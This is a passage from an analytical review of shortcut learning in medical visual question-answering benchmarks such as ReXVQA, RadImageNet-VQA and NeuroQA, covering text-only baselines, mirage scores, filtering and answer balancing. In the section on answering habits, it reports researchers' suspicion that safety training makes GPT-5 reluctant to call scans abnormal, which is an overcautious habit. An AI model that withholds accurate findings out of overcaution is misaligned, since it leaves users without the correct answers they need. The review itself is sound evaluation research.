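That claim is too strong. The percentages fit 198 answers, of which MedGemma got 166 right and the best resident 153. A lead of 13 questions could be luck, although MedGemma's larger lead over the residents' average of 70.9% probably isn't. The residents also agreed with one another more than with the models, so some of their wrong answers may reflect a shared reading of the X-ray that differs from the report, which is treated as correct.

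### A model that never received an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues tested how much the questions alone reveal about the answers by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images. They trained it on a single small computer, using 100,000 of the roughly 573,000 public training questions with the X-rays removed. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to include the questions.

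On the held-out test questions, this text-only model outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. If these were the same three residents and the 10% means percentage points, the model scored more than about 81%. Asadi and colleagues also say it ranked first on the benchmark, which would put it above MedGemma's 83.2% if the ranking included MedGemma.

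The comparison with the residents is less reliable than the one with other models, because the residents' 200 cases may not represent the whole test set. Qwen2.5-VL scored 77.8% on those cases but 66.6% on all the private questions, while Phi-3.5 scored 37.9% and 58.0%, respectively. Differences this large would almost never occur by chance in a random sample, so the sample or the testing conditions probably differed.

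The text-only model could not have recalled the private test questions, since nobody outside the benchmark's team had them. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and test questions, using the same kind of prompt and the same collection of reports. A language model that follows one prompt hundreds of thousands of times produces recurring patterns. It may favour certain findings, phrase correct options more carefully than wrong ones, or choose wrong options that rarely occur in real reports. Asadi and colleagues attribute the score to such hidden cues but do not identify which ones their model used.

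Their model also wrote explanations of its answers as though it had examined the X-ray, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. A convincing description of an image is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

Replacing templates with a language model did not remove the shortcuts, and it may have made them harder to control. ECG-QA used templates and could control the mix of answers, and its question-only model barely did better than always guessing the majority answer. The two text-only models and question formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but ECG-QA shows that answers in a template-based benchmark need not be predictable from the questions alone.

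### Trained and untrained baselines

Researchers often check for shortcuts by giving an existing model the questions without the images. This finds only the questions that the model can already answer. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts, which rely on facts a model learned before the test, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, from statistical shortcuts, which rely on regularities in the benchmark itself. In CV-Bench, a set of questions about pictures, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one. General knowledge doesn't help a model answer these questions, but a model that trains on some of them can learn the pattern and apply it to the rest.

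Most benchmarks have no training questions, so Brown and colleagues divide the test set into five parts. They train a text-only model on four parts and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored it on every part. The table compares these scores with the same model's scores before training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the gold option.

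| Benchmark | Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | Templates about videos of rooms | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| CV-Bench | Templates about pictures | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMStar | Chosen because they need the image | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| MMMU, multiple choice | College-level questions, no templates | 34.2% | 33.6% |

Before training, the model scores about the same on VSI-Bench and MMStar, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training adds nearly 14 points on VSI-Bench but only five on MMStar, so VSI-Bench has many more patterns to learn. Judging by the untrained scores alone, both benchmarks would seem to need the image equally.

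On MMMU, by contrast, training doesn't help the small model, but GPT-4o, which knows much more, answers 52.3% of the questions correctly without the images. A small trained baseline model can therefore miss shortcuts that rely on knowledge, just as an untrained baseline misses statistical ones. The text-only model for ReXVQA could have used both kinds of shortcut. Comparing its scores before and after training would show how much it learned from the benchmark's patterns, though training also teaches some medicine.

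Either baseline gives only a lower bound on how well a model can score through shortcuts. A larger model, or one trained on all 573,000 ReXVQA questions, might find more cues. Some shortcuts also involve the image, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, which a text-only model can't detect.

### Does the result show that other models ignore the image?

The text-only result is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, at least for models that have trained on its questions. It is much weaker evidence about the models that scored lower. The text-only model had trained on 100,000 examples of how GPT-4o writes questions and answers for ReXVQA. Pal and colleagues tested existing models and describe no fine-tuning on the benchmark, so MedGemma may not have trained on any such examples. That difference in training could have let the text-only model outscore MedGemma even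 if MedGemma was using the X-rays.

A fairer comparison would fine-tune one multimodal model on the training questions and test it with and without the images. Brown and colleagues did this for VSI-Bench with LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that processes video:

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
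| After fine-tuning on 10,000 similar questions | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| Gain | 20.4 points | 18.8 points | 1.6 points |

The model's score rose by 20 points with the videos and by nearly as much without them, so most of the improvement could have come from learning the benchmark's patterns rather than from understanding videos better. The same could happen to any multimodal model that trains on ReXVQA before appearing on its leaderboard.

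There is also direct evidence that some chest X-ray models use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) kept yes/no questions fixed and swapped the X-rays. MedGemma 1.5, a later version of ReXVQA's best model, changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the new X-ray should have reversed the answer, but only 24% when the answer should have stayed the same. On the full set of questions, however, a text-only model beat two of the five multimodal models. Models therefore differ in whether they use the image, and a total score can't show which ones do. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), an individual answer alone also doesn't show whether a model ignored an image it received.

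Some commentators drew broader conclusions. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper damning and wrote of the top rank without images that "you know something is deeply wrong". That is a fair description of the benchmark, but Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. Pal and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly, and the conference version of their paper appeared before the experiment. They could reasonably answer that ReXVQA remains useful for comparing models that have never trained on it. The natural way to support that defence would be to test each model on the questions alone, without training it on the benchmark.

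ReXVQA remains in use. *DiCT* (2026), which uses CT scans to help train X-ray models, tests a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,547 ReXVQA questions about identifying abnormalities. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 66.9% before the training stage that used ReXVQA's measurement questions, and to 67.7% after it. Practice on those questions therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain, but testing the model without the X-rays would show how much of the 67.7% depends on the image.

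### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well untrained models do without images. Their mirage score compares a model's accuracy in the two conditions:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, a model that scores 80% with the images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. The researchers calculated this score for four leading models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini) on six benchmarks, which included three medical or biological ones but not ReXVQA. The models' mirage scores averaged 70–80%, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

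As with MedQA-MM, a model may use the image even for questions that it could have answered from the text. These figures therefore don't show that the images contributed only the remaining 20–30% of performance, which is how The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* interpreted them.

The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though the questions gave it no help. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies would correct for this. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. The correction lowers its mirage score from 67% to 52.5%.

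Even the corrected figure doesn't come entirely from shortcuts, because some medical questions describe the patient's symptoms and history, which a doctor would also use. A high mirage score is more worrying for questions that ask only what an X-ray shows.

The reported scores are not entirely consistent. Asadi and colleagues report that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy it gained from them, which would put every mirage score above 50%. But in their filtering experiment, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images without seeing the images (32%). Its accuracy with them was 68.8%, which gives a mirage score of 47%. The two experiments may have used separate runs.

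### Filtering out the questions that models can guess

B-Clean, the filtering method that Asadi and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Test every model in the comparison on all the questions without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
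4. Compare the original models, with the images, on the questions that remain.

The researchers applied it to three benchmarks without the optional step. The table gives accuracy with the images before and after filtering.

| | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,042 → 240 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,730 → 428 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
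| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removes about three quarters of the questions, but many of these could be questions that do need the image and that one model happened to guess correctly. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

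The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. These are, by design, the questions that every model got wrong when guessing from the text. A model that combines what it sees with what the text makes likely will do worse on them than on ordinary questions, because the text always points to a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores mean little in themselves and recommend them only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. There is little evidence that the scores are useful even for that. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. Second and third place swapped on two of them, but those two models' filtered scores were no more than two points apart.

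Without the optional step, the filter also misses the kind of shortcut that the text-only model used on ReXVQA. The three models had not trained for the test, so filtering with them would leave in many questions that a trained model could answer from the text. A benchmark with a public training set needs the trained filter most, because its developers expect people to train on it.

Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to filter out 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. This widened the gap between the fine-tuned model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the model still scored 32.0% without the video, and the filter changed what the benchmark covers. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

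Filtering also cannot correct wrong gold answers, and it can make them more common. A model that guesses sensibly from the text is less likely to match a wrong gold answer, so the filter is more likely to keep a question that has one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 gold answers are wrong, and the filter removes 75% of the sound questions but only half of the faulty ones. The share of wrong answers then rises from 5% to almost 10%. Someone who can read the images would need to check the remaining questions again, which takes less work when only a few hundred are left.

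## RadImageNet-VQA: what fine-tuning on templates improves

The text-only model for ReXVQA learned a benchmark's patterns without any images. Most developers train on questions and images together, which makes it harder to tell what a model has learned. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on millions of template questions about CT and MRI scans, which raised the models' average accuracy by about 20 points, to nearly 80%. The researchers reported scores for each task and answer format, so we can estimate which gains needed the images.

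### One label, nine questions

The record behind each image is very short. RadImageNet, an older collection that experts labelled, lists the type of scan, one of eight body regions, and a single diagnostic label, which is either "normal" or one of 97 pathologies. A program turned 750,000 of these images into 750,000 captions and 6.75 million questions, or nine questions per image. The advertised total of 7.5 million counts both. A knee scan with the label "meniscal abnormality" (damage to the knee's cartilage pads) might produce these questions:

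| Task | Format | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Open | Which body part is visible in this image? | Knee |
| Region | Yes/no, present | Can you see the knee? | Yes |
| Region | Yes/no, absent | Can you see the lung? | No |
| Region | Four options | Select the correct anatomical region | Knee |
| Abnormality | Yes/no | Does the knee look abnormal? | Yes |
| Pathology | Open | What condition is affecting the knee? | Meniscal abnormality |
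| Pathology | Yes/no, present | Is meniscal abnormality present? | Yes |
| Pathology | Yes/no, absent | Is fracture present? | No |
| Pathology | Four options | What is the most likely pathology in this image? | Meniscal abnormality |

In the multiple-choice pathology questions, the wrong options come from the same body region, and one option is always "no pathology seen". The test set uses the same templates as the training set but different images. It has 9,000 questions about 1,000 images, 719 of them abnormal. Because each image has only one label, a model that correctly names a second problem in the same image is marked wrong.

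### Gains by task and format

Questions from RadImageNet-VQA made up about 95% of the fine-tuning data, and the rest came from other medical datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Question type | LLaVA-OneVision | Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, open | 48.4 → 99.4 | 49.6 → 99.4 | 37.5 → 99.3 |
| Region, present | 82.7 → 87.4 | 90.7 → 95.2 | 84.9 → 93.4 |
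| Region, absent | 81.3 → 97.8 | 85.1 → 97.6 | 79.1 → 97.3 |
| Region, four options | 88.7 → 99.4 | 88.9 → 98.9 | 80.5 → 98.5 |
| Abnormality | 49.8 → 87.6 | 47.9 → 87.7 | 69.5 → 85.9 |
| Pathology, open | 16.0 → 42.6 | 15.7 → 41.2 | 9.8 → 39.2 |
| Pathology, present | 55.3 → 67.2 | 57.0 → 84.3 | 69.2 → 74.7 |
| Pathology, absent | 61.3 → 77.2 | 78.8 → 65.3 | 47.4 → 68.1 |
| Pathology, four options | 33.6 → 60.1 | 29.6 → 49.9 | 30.1 → 53.4 |
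| Mean | 57.5 → 79.9 | 60.4 → 79.9 | 56.4 → 78.9 |

The largest gains, 50 to 62 points, are on open questions about the region, and probably come mostly from learning which terms the benchmark expects. Before fine-tuning, the same models already picked the right region 80–89% of the time when given four options. On an open question about an abdominal scan, a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may answer "bladder" when the gold answer is "abdomen". GPT-5, which was not trained on the benchmark, got 71% right when the question was "Which part of the body does this image belong to?" and 8% when it was "What specific anatomical structure is highlighted?", although the gold answer to both is a region. The multiple-choice gains of 10 to 18 points are a better estimate of how much recognition improved.

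On the abnormality questions, always answering "yes" would score 71.9%, more than any of the three models scored before training. Learning to say "yes" more often could account for 2 to 24 points of the gain, depending on the model. The remaining 14 to 16 points can't come from a constant answer, so they are better evidence that the models learned something from the images.

Lingshu-7B's accuracy rose 27 points on pathologies that were present and fell 13.5 points on those that were absent. Its balanced accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 74.8%, which means much of the change was a shift towards answering "yes". The other two models gained 13 to 14 points in balanced accuracy.

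Naming the pathology remained hard after fine-tuning. Some of the gain on open questions again comes from learning the dataset's vocabulary, since a broken bone is labelled "fracture" in the knee but "osseous disruption" in the hip. Recognising the body region also helps. Of the 75 spine images in the test set, 28 are labelled "disc pathology", so a model that gave that answer for every spine would be right on 37% of them. A text-only test would not detect this shortcut, because it depends on recognising the region from the image.

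The open pathology scores are also less certain than the others. A language model judged the answers, and two human reviewers agreed with it on 94% of a sample of region answers but only 81% and 77% of the pathology answers. Butsanets and colleagues report that rare conditions, such as an injury to the Lisfranc ligament in the foot, stayed difficult. That injury has only 37 training images and three test images, so its score is unreliable.

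### How answering habits affect scores

Butsanets and colleagues also broke down the zero-shot scores by template. InternVL3.5-14B, an openly available general-purpose model, seems far better than GPT-5 at spotting abnormal scans:

| Template | Questions | InternVL3.5-14B | MedGemma | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the {anatomy} look abnormal? | 266 | 77.1% | 60.9% | 25.9% |
| Does this scan reveal any abnormalities? | 220 | 76.4% | 56.4% | 18.2% |
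| Is there an abnormality present? | 256 | 73.0% | 55.9% | 44.5% |
| Is this image abnormal? | 258 | 71.3% | 48.4% | 20.2% |

Two systems that ignore the image could produce most of the 51-point gap on the first template. A system that answers "yes" 95% of the time is right on 95% of abnormal images and 5% of normal ones, so its accuracy is 0.719 × 95 + 0.281 × 5 = 69.7%. A system that answers "no" 95% of the time scores 30.3%, which is 39.4 points lower. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

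InternVL's 77% is only five points above what always answering "yes" would score, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. GPT-5's 27.5% across all four templates is almost exactly what always answering "no" would score. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reluctant to call an image abnormal. That could explain GPT-5's total, but Gemini's 17.8% is too low for always answering "no", which would be right on every normal image. Gemini must have called some normal images abnormal or given answers that the scoring program didn't recognise as yes or no.

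For questions about a particular pathology, the researchers scored present and absent cases separately:

| Template (accuracy when present / absent) | InternVL3.5-14B | GPT-5 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there signs of {pathology}? | 84.7 / 48.4 | 51.0 / 73.7 | 49.0 / 81.7 |
| Does the patient have {pathology}? | 87.2 / 22.3 | 57.4 / 59.7 | 59.0 / 68.0 |
| Is the {anatomy} affected by {pathology}? | 88.4 / 18.5 | 54.2 / 61.0 | 53.2 / 77.0 |
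| Is there evidence of {pathology} in this image? | 86.2 / 47.7 | 53.2 / 78.4 | 52.3 / 84.9 |
| Is {pathology} present? | 87.1 / 31.6 | 50.7 / 68.4 | 57.7 / 75.3 |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones. For absent cases of the "evidence" template, the paper gives 7.71% for InternVL and 8.44% for GPT-5, and cites them as examples of extreme sensitivity to wording. But there were 218 such questions, and no whole number of correct answers gives either percentage. The models' totals over all 1,000 absent cases imply 104 and 171 correct answers on this template, or 47.71% and 78.44%, so each published figure seems to be missing its first digit.

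Even with this correction, InternVL's accuracy on absent cases ranges from 18.5% to 48.4% across templates, while its accuracy on present cases hardly changes. The templates were paired with different images, but with about 200 questions per template, a 30-point difference is not due to chance. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) similarly found that small changes to a prompt greatly affected medical models' accuracy and refusals.

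These habits also affect the comparison between general-purpose and medical models. Butsanets and colleagues report that general-purpose models lead on yes/no pathology questions. InternVL3.5-14B leads on cases where the pathology is present, but its balanced accuracy is 60%, while four of the five medical models reach 66–68%. The paper also lists overall averages of 51.5% and 48.9% for two medical models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision, but their nine listed scores average 62.3% and 62.1%, respectively. These are close to InternVL's 63.6%, the highest average.

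Comparing models' scores on each template can help locate a problem. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) tested models on clinical guidelines, and every model scored lowest on a template about when a child should return for follow-up, with scores from 14% to 57%. A template that is hard for every model may be faulty or just difficult. If only some models fail on a template, their answering habits are a more likely cause.

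### Is the dataset free of linguistic shortcuts?

Butsanets and colleagues tested models on RadImageNet-VQA without the images. The models scored 2–10% on open questions and about 25%, which is chance, on multiple-choice questions. On two older sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, models scored 11.5–33% without images. The low scores on RadImageNet-VQA are good evidence that models can rarely answer its questions from general medical knowledge alone.

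However, the text-only test used existing models rather than one trained on the questions, so it could easily miss statistical shortcuts like those found in ReXVQA. It also left out the yes/no questions, which make up five of the nine question types. Simple rules beat some of the reported text-only scores. Always answering "abdomen" gets 31.3% of the open region questions right, and always choosing "no pathology seen" should get 28.1% of the multiple-choice pathology questions right.

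A trained text-only model could probably do better, because the options reveal the region and some labels are much more common than others. If the program draws wrong options evenly from a region's other labels, "disc pathology" would be an option in about 42 of the 75 spine questions, including the 28 where it is correct. A model that picked it whenever possible and otherwise guessed would score about 48% on the spine questions. The fine-tuned models scored 50–60% on multiple-choice pathology questions overall, so a trained text-only baseline could greatly change how we interpret those scores. It would matter less for the region questions, where accuracy near 99% must come mostly from the images.

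The paper's appendix qualifies its main claim, noting that a few text-based shortcuts remain. Without the image, Lingshu-7B often guessed a common disease of whichever region the question named, such as pneumonia for the lung.

*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a fine-tuned model can answer from the text alone. The researchers generated questions from annotated images of gallbladder operations and trained a version of LLaVA-OneVision on them. On questions about what an instrument was doing, the model scored 79.4 with the images and 72.6 without them. The questions named the instrument, which often reveals its likely action. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral description or a marker on the image, the model's score with the images fell to 29.7. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar wording, because the model had trained only on the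 original questions.

### Questions in new words

Butsanets and colleagues also tried their fine-tuned models on questions outside the templates, using three images (a shoulder, a spine and an abdomen), and described the answers without scoring them. The models often recognised the anatomy, but some answers were clearly wrong. When asked to find the liver "in this shoulder image", Lingshu answered "supraspinatus", a shoulder muscle, although the scan showed an abdomen. It had apparently followed the question instead of the scan. Three images are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. Even if a model had handled all three perfectly, its true success rate could be as low as 29% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval).

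Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust the Answer*, ran a much larger test on surgical images. They reworded 35 questions, which gave 2,754 pairs of an image and a question, and left the images and gold answers unchanged. They scored how closely the answers matched the gold wording, from 0 to 1. Two models trained on the original questions fell from 0.78 to 0.47 and from 0.59 to 0.44. Three models without this training changed less, by between −0.11 and +0.04. The fine-tuned models still scored highest on the reworded questions, so some of what they had learned carried over.

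Some of the new wordings also changed how a reader would interpret the question. For example, "What is the state of bipolar forceps?" became a question about what function the forceps were performing. A model can learn from the training questions that "state" means the instrument's current action, but that helps only on this benchmark. In *SurgViVQA* (2025), which uses surgical videos, every model also did worse on questions outside the templates.

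### How many examples does fine-tuning need?

RadImageNet-VQA has 6.75 million training questions but does not test whether fewer would have been enough. *3D-RAD* (Gai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a learning curve for template questions about chest CT scans, made by training a 4-billion-parameter model on random samples of its questions. One task asks whether any of 18 findings is present. Two others ask whether a finding is new, persistent, resolved or never present, one with the results of earlier scans in the question and one without.

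| Share of training questions | Is the finding present? | Change over time, history given | Change over time, no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 24.3% | 25.4% |
| 1% | 80.9% | 61.0% | 41.2% |
| 10% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 48.1% |
| 100% | 82.4% | 74.8% | 49.3% |
| Questions at 100% | 100,170 | 13,158 | 13,158 |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the last two columns, but its other tables and its discussion support this order.)

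On the first task, training on about 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 100,000. But a model could produce the same curve by learning to say "no" if about 80% of the gold answers are "no". Gai and colleagues do not report that share, but another of their models scored 18.0% before training, as it would if it always said "yes" and 82% of the answers were "no". Always saying "no" would then score 82%, about the same as the fully trained model. This is only a possibility, since the low score could also have come from answers in the wrong format, but a majority baseline would settle it.

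The history task also has a shortcut. If the question shows that a finding was absent from every earlier scan, the finding can't be persistent or resolved, which leaves two of the four answers. A model could learn this rule from a few examples without using the scan. This may be why the model reached 61% after training on only about 130 questions.

As with emrQA, a small sample of questions still covered many cases. Each scan has 18 yes/no questions, so the 1% sample probably included about 900 of the 5,565 training scans. Gai and colleagues describe one list of wordings per task and no separate list for testing, so the curve probably does not measure performance on new templates.

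Other recent learning curves tell us even less about templates:

- **VQA-RAD:** *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) used clinicians' questions. One model scored 61.9% with a quarter of the training set, roughly 450 questions, and 57.1% with all of it. The paper suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. The percentages fit a test of 252 questions, however, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.
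- **General medical training data:** *Lingshu* (2025), which introduced the medical model of that name, varied the share of a broad training collection. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 52% to 62%, with the steepest gains in the first quarter of the data. SLAKE levelled off early, but the mixture of sources makes it impossible to tell what template questions contributed.

Among these studies, only *3D-RAD* varies the number of template questions while keeping the task the same, but it can't distinguish better reading of scans from learning the usual answers.

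### Separating format from content

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, used control groups to separate what a model learns about format from what it learns about images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 questions, 5,972 from SLAKE and 1,793 from VQA-RAD. Neither dataset is purely templated, but the same control-group design would work for template benchmarks.

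One version of the model was trained only on the questions and answers. Two others were also trained to draw a box around an organ, one with the correct boxes and one with boxes shuffled between examples. The version trained on shuffled boxes could learn the format of a box but not where organs are. Box overlap is scored from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Training | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed | Box overlap |
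|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 64.6% | 38.1% | 66.2% | 0.11 |
| Answers only | 80.0% | 77.1% | 29.0% | 66.6% | No boxes |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 80.3% | 79.7% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 0.02 |
| Answers and correct boxes | 83.0% | 78.4% | 29.0% | 65.2% | 0.39 |

Training more than doubled the score on SLAKE's open questions but lowered it by nine points on VQA-RAD's, although both sets were in the training data. If the model had mainly become better at reading scans, both scores should have risen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to SLAKE's style of answer, since SLAKE supplied most of the examples. Their scoring counts matching words, so adopting that style would raise the SLAKE score.

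When trained on shuffled boxes as a control, the model produced a readable box for all 418 test requests, but the boxes were in the wrong places. Only training on correct boxes taught it to locate organs. Memorisation of the images explains little of this improvement. Of the 168 images in the box test, 81 were also in the training set, but on the other 87 the overlap between predicted and correct boxes was 0.36, nearly as high as the overall 0.39.

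A similar control for RadImageNet-VQA would train one model on the real data and another on the same questions and answers with the images shuffled. The second model could learn the templates, the labels and the most common answers, but not how a pathology looks. The difference between their scores would be a much better estimate of what the first model learned about reading scans during fine-tuning than its gain over the model before fine-tuning.

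## NeuroQA: removing shortcuts from a template benchmark

A control with shuffled images measures shortcuts in a benchmark that already exists. Abbasi and colleagues instead tried to remove the shortcuts from *NeuroQA* before releasing it in May 2026. NeuroQA has 56,953 questions about 3D brain MRI scans of 12,977 people aged 5 to 104. The scans come from 12 research collections, and a program filled 203 templates from three kinds of record:

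| Record | Example of a template |
|---|---|
| Measurements by FreeSurfer, a program that outlines brain structures on a scan and calculates their volumes | Is the right hippocampal volume above the population median (N mL)? |
| Clinical records, such as diagnoses and cognitive test results | Is this brain scan from a child with above average cognitive performance? |
| Structured fields from radiology reports | Is there evidence of hemorrhage within the lesion? |

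About 46% of the questions are yes/no, 34% have four options and 20% are open. NeuroQA splits them by person, with 40,355 for training, 5,524 in a public test set, 5,581 in a private test set and the rest for validation.

### The rules for removing shortcuts

In the first version, the majority-per-template baseline scored more than 80% on the closed questions (yes/no and multiple-choice). The researchers then applied these rules:

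1. Drop a template if one answer is correct for more than 95% of its questions.
2. If the most frequent answer is correct for 70–95% of a template's questions, discard some of the questions with that answer.
3. Keep equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for each template within each collection.
4. Give every multiple-choice question four options, and place the gold answer equally often in each position.
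5. Delete the names of the collections from the questions, since the name of an Alzheimer's study hints at the diagnosis.

For example, if a yes/no template has 900 "no" answers and 100 "yes" answers, always answering "no" scores 90%. Keeping all 100 "yes" questions and a random 100 of the "no" questions lowers this to 50%.

The rules brought the majority-per-template score down to 44.6%, about five points above chance (39.5%). If the yes/no questions are exactly balanced, those five points must come from the multiple-choice questions, where the most frequent answer would be right about 37% of the time instead of 25%. Rule 4 stops a system from gaining by always choosing option B, but "mild" can still be the most common answer wherever it appears. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the remaining five points to biology. For instance, severe damage to the brain's white matter is rare in healthy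 people, and balancing the answers would have required discarding clinically meaningful questions.

### What balancing misses

The majority-per-template baseline ignores the numbers in a question, so it cannot use a person's age. After expert reviewers pointed out that nobody can judge whether a brain structure is unusually small without knowing the person's age, the researchers added ages to 6,445 questions. This made the questions more sensible, but it also added a clue to the answer that a text-only system could learn. Suppose half of a dementia template's questions are about people over 75 and half are about younger people, and the answer is "yes" for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. The template is balanced overall, but a system that answers "yes" for the older group and "no" for the younger group scores 70%.

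The collection a scan came from is another cue. Abbasi and colleagues also list a majority score for each collection, and these average about 49% when weighted by the number of questions. Knowing the collection therefore seems to raise the score by about four points. Even with the collection's name deleted, a child's age or the look of the scan can reveal it.

A text-only model trained on NeuroQA's questions would show how much such cues add, but the researchers do not report one. Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison for VSI-Bench, the template benchmark about videos of rooms. Giving the most frequent answer for each task scored 34.0%. A simple statistical model that also used details of the question, such as which object it named, scored 43.0%, or 38.8% when the researchers did not split questions about the same room between training and test data. A majority baseline can therefore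 underestimate by five to nine points what a model can score without the videos.

Balancing more features is not a complete solution either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often in positive and negative phrases, so no single word is a cue. A system can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn, because the pairs carry the meaning. They also argue that many such correlations are knowledge that a system should have. For example, a doctor can legitimately use the knowledge that severe white matter damage is rare in healthy people.

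Like filtering, balancing can concentrate errors in the gold answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a finding, and the record is wrong for 3% of the people who have it and 3% of those who don't. The record then marks about 77 people as having the finding, 28 or 29 of them wrongly. If the builder keeps these 77 and a random 77 of the others, the share of wrong gold answers rises from 3% to almost 19%, which lowers the label ceiling from 97% to about 81%.

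### Why the public test set has a higher floor

On the public test set, the majority-per-template baseline scores 49.4% instead of 44.6%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the yes/no questions, on which the baseline scores 57.4%. This is surprising, since rule 3 made "yes" and "no" equally common.

Chance is the likely explanation. NeuroQA seems to have balanced the full set of questions and then split it by person, which can leave a template unbalanced within the test set. If a template has 20 test questions and both answers are equally likely, the more common answer will be right for about 59% of them on average. With NeuroQA's template sizes, this effect alone would produce a yes/no score of about 58% if the baseline takes each template's most frequent answer from the test set itself.

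A system under test couldn't do this, because it doesn't have access to the test answers. If it learned each template's usual answer from the balanced training questions, it would score about 50% on the yes/no questions and 45% overall. So 44.6% seems a fairer floor, even for the public test set.

### The shortcut score

Abbasi and colleagues summarise each result with a shortcut score:

shortcut score = 1 − (model accuracy − text-only accuracy) / (100% − text-only accuracy)

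A perfect model gets a shortcut score of 0, and a model that only matches the text-only baseline gets 1. The researchers also trained a small neural network, with about a million parameters, on NeuroQA's scans and questions. It answered 43.7% of the closed test questions correctly, compared with 49.4% for the text-only baseline, so its shortcut score is 1 − (43.7 − 49.4) / (100 − 49.4) = 1.11.

| | Yes/no | Four options | All closed questions | Shortcut score |
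|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 39.5% | 1.20 |
| Majority per template | 57.4% | 38.1% | 49.4% | 1.00 |
| Two clinicians, average on 90 questions | 52.1% | 35.3% | 48.9% | 1.01 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.1% | 33.2% | 47.5% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.0% | 34.6% | 46.3% | 1.06 |
| Trained image network | 56.8% | 25.5% | 43.7% | 1.11 |

A value above 1 means only that the model scored below the baseline. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence that the model used shortcuts. Random guessing, which uses no shortcut, gets 1.20, higher than the 1.00 from always giving the usual answer. A value above 1 also doesn't show that a model ignored the scan. The scans clearly helped Gemini-3.1-Pro, which scored 47.7% with them and 39.0%, about the same as chance, without them. Both scores are on the same questions, which leave out comparisons between two scans.

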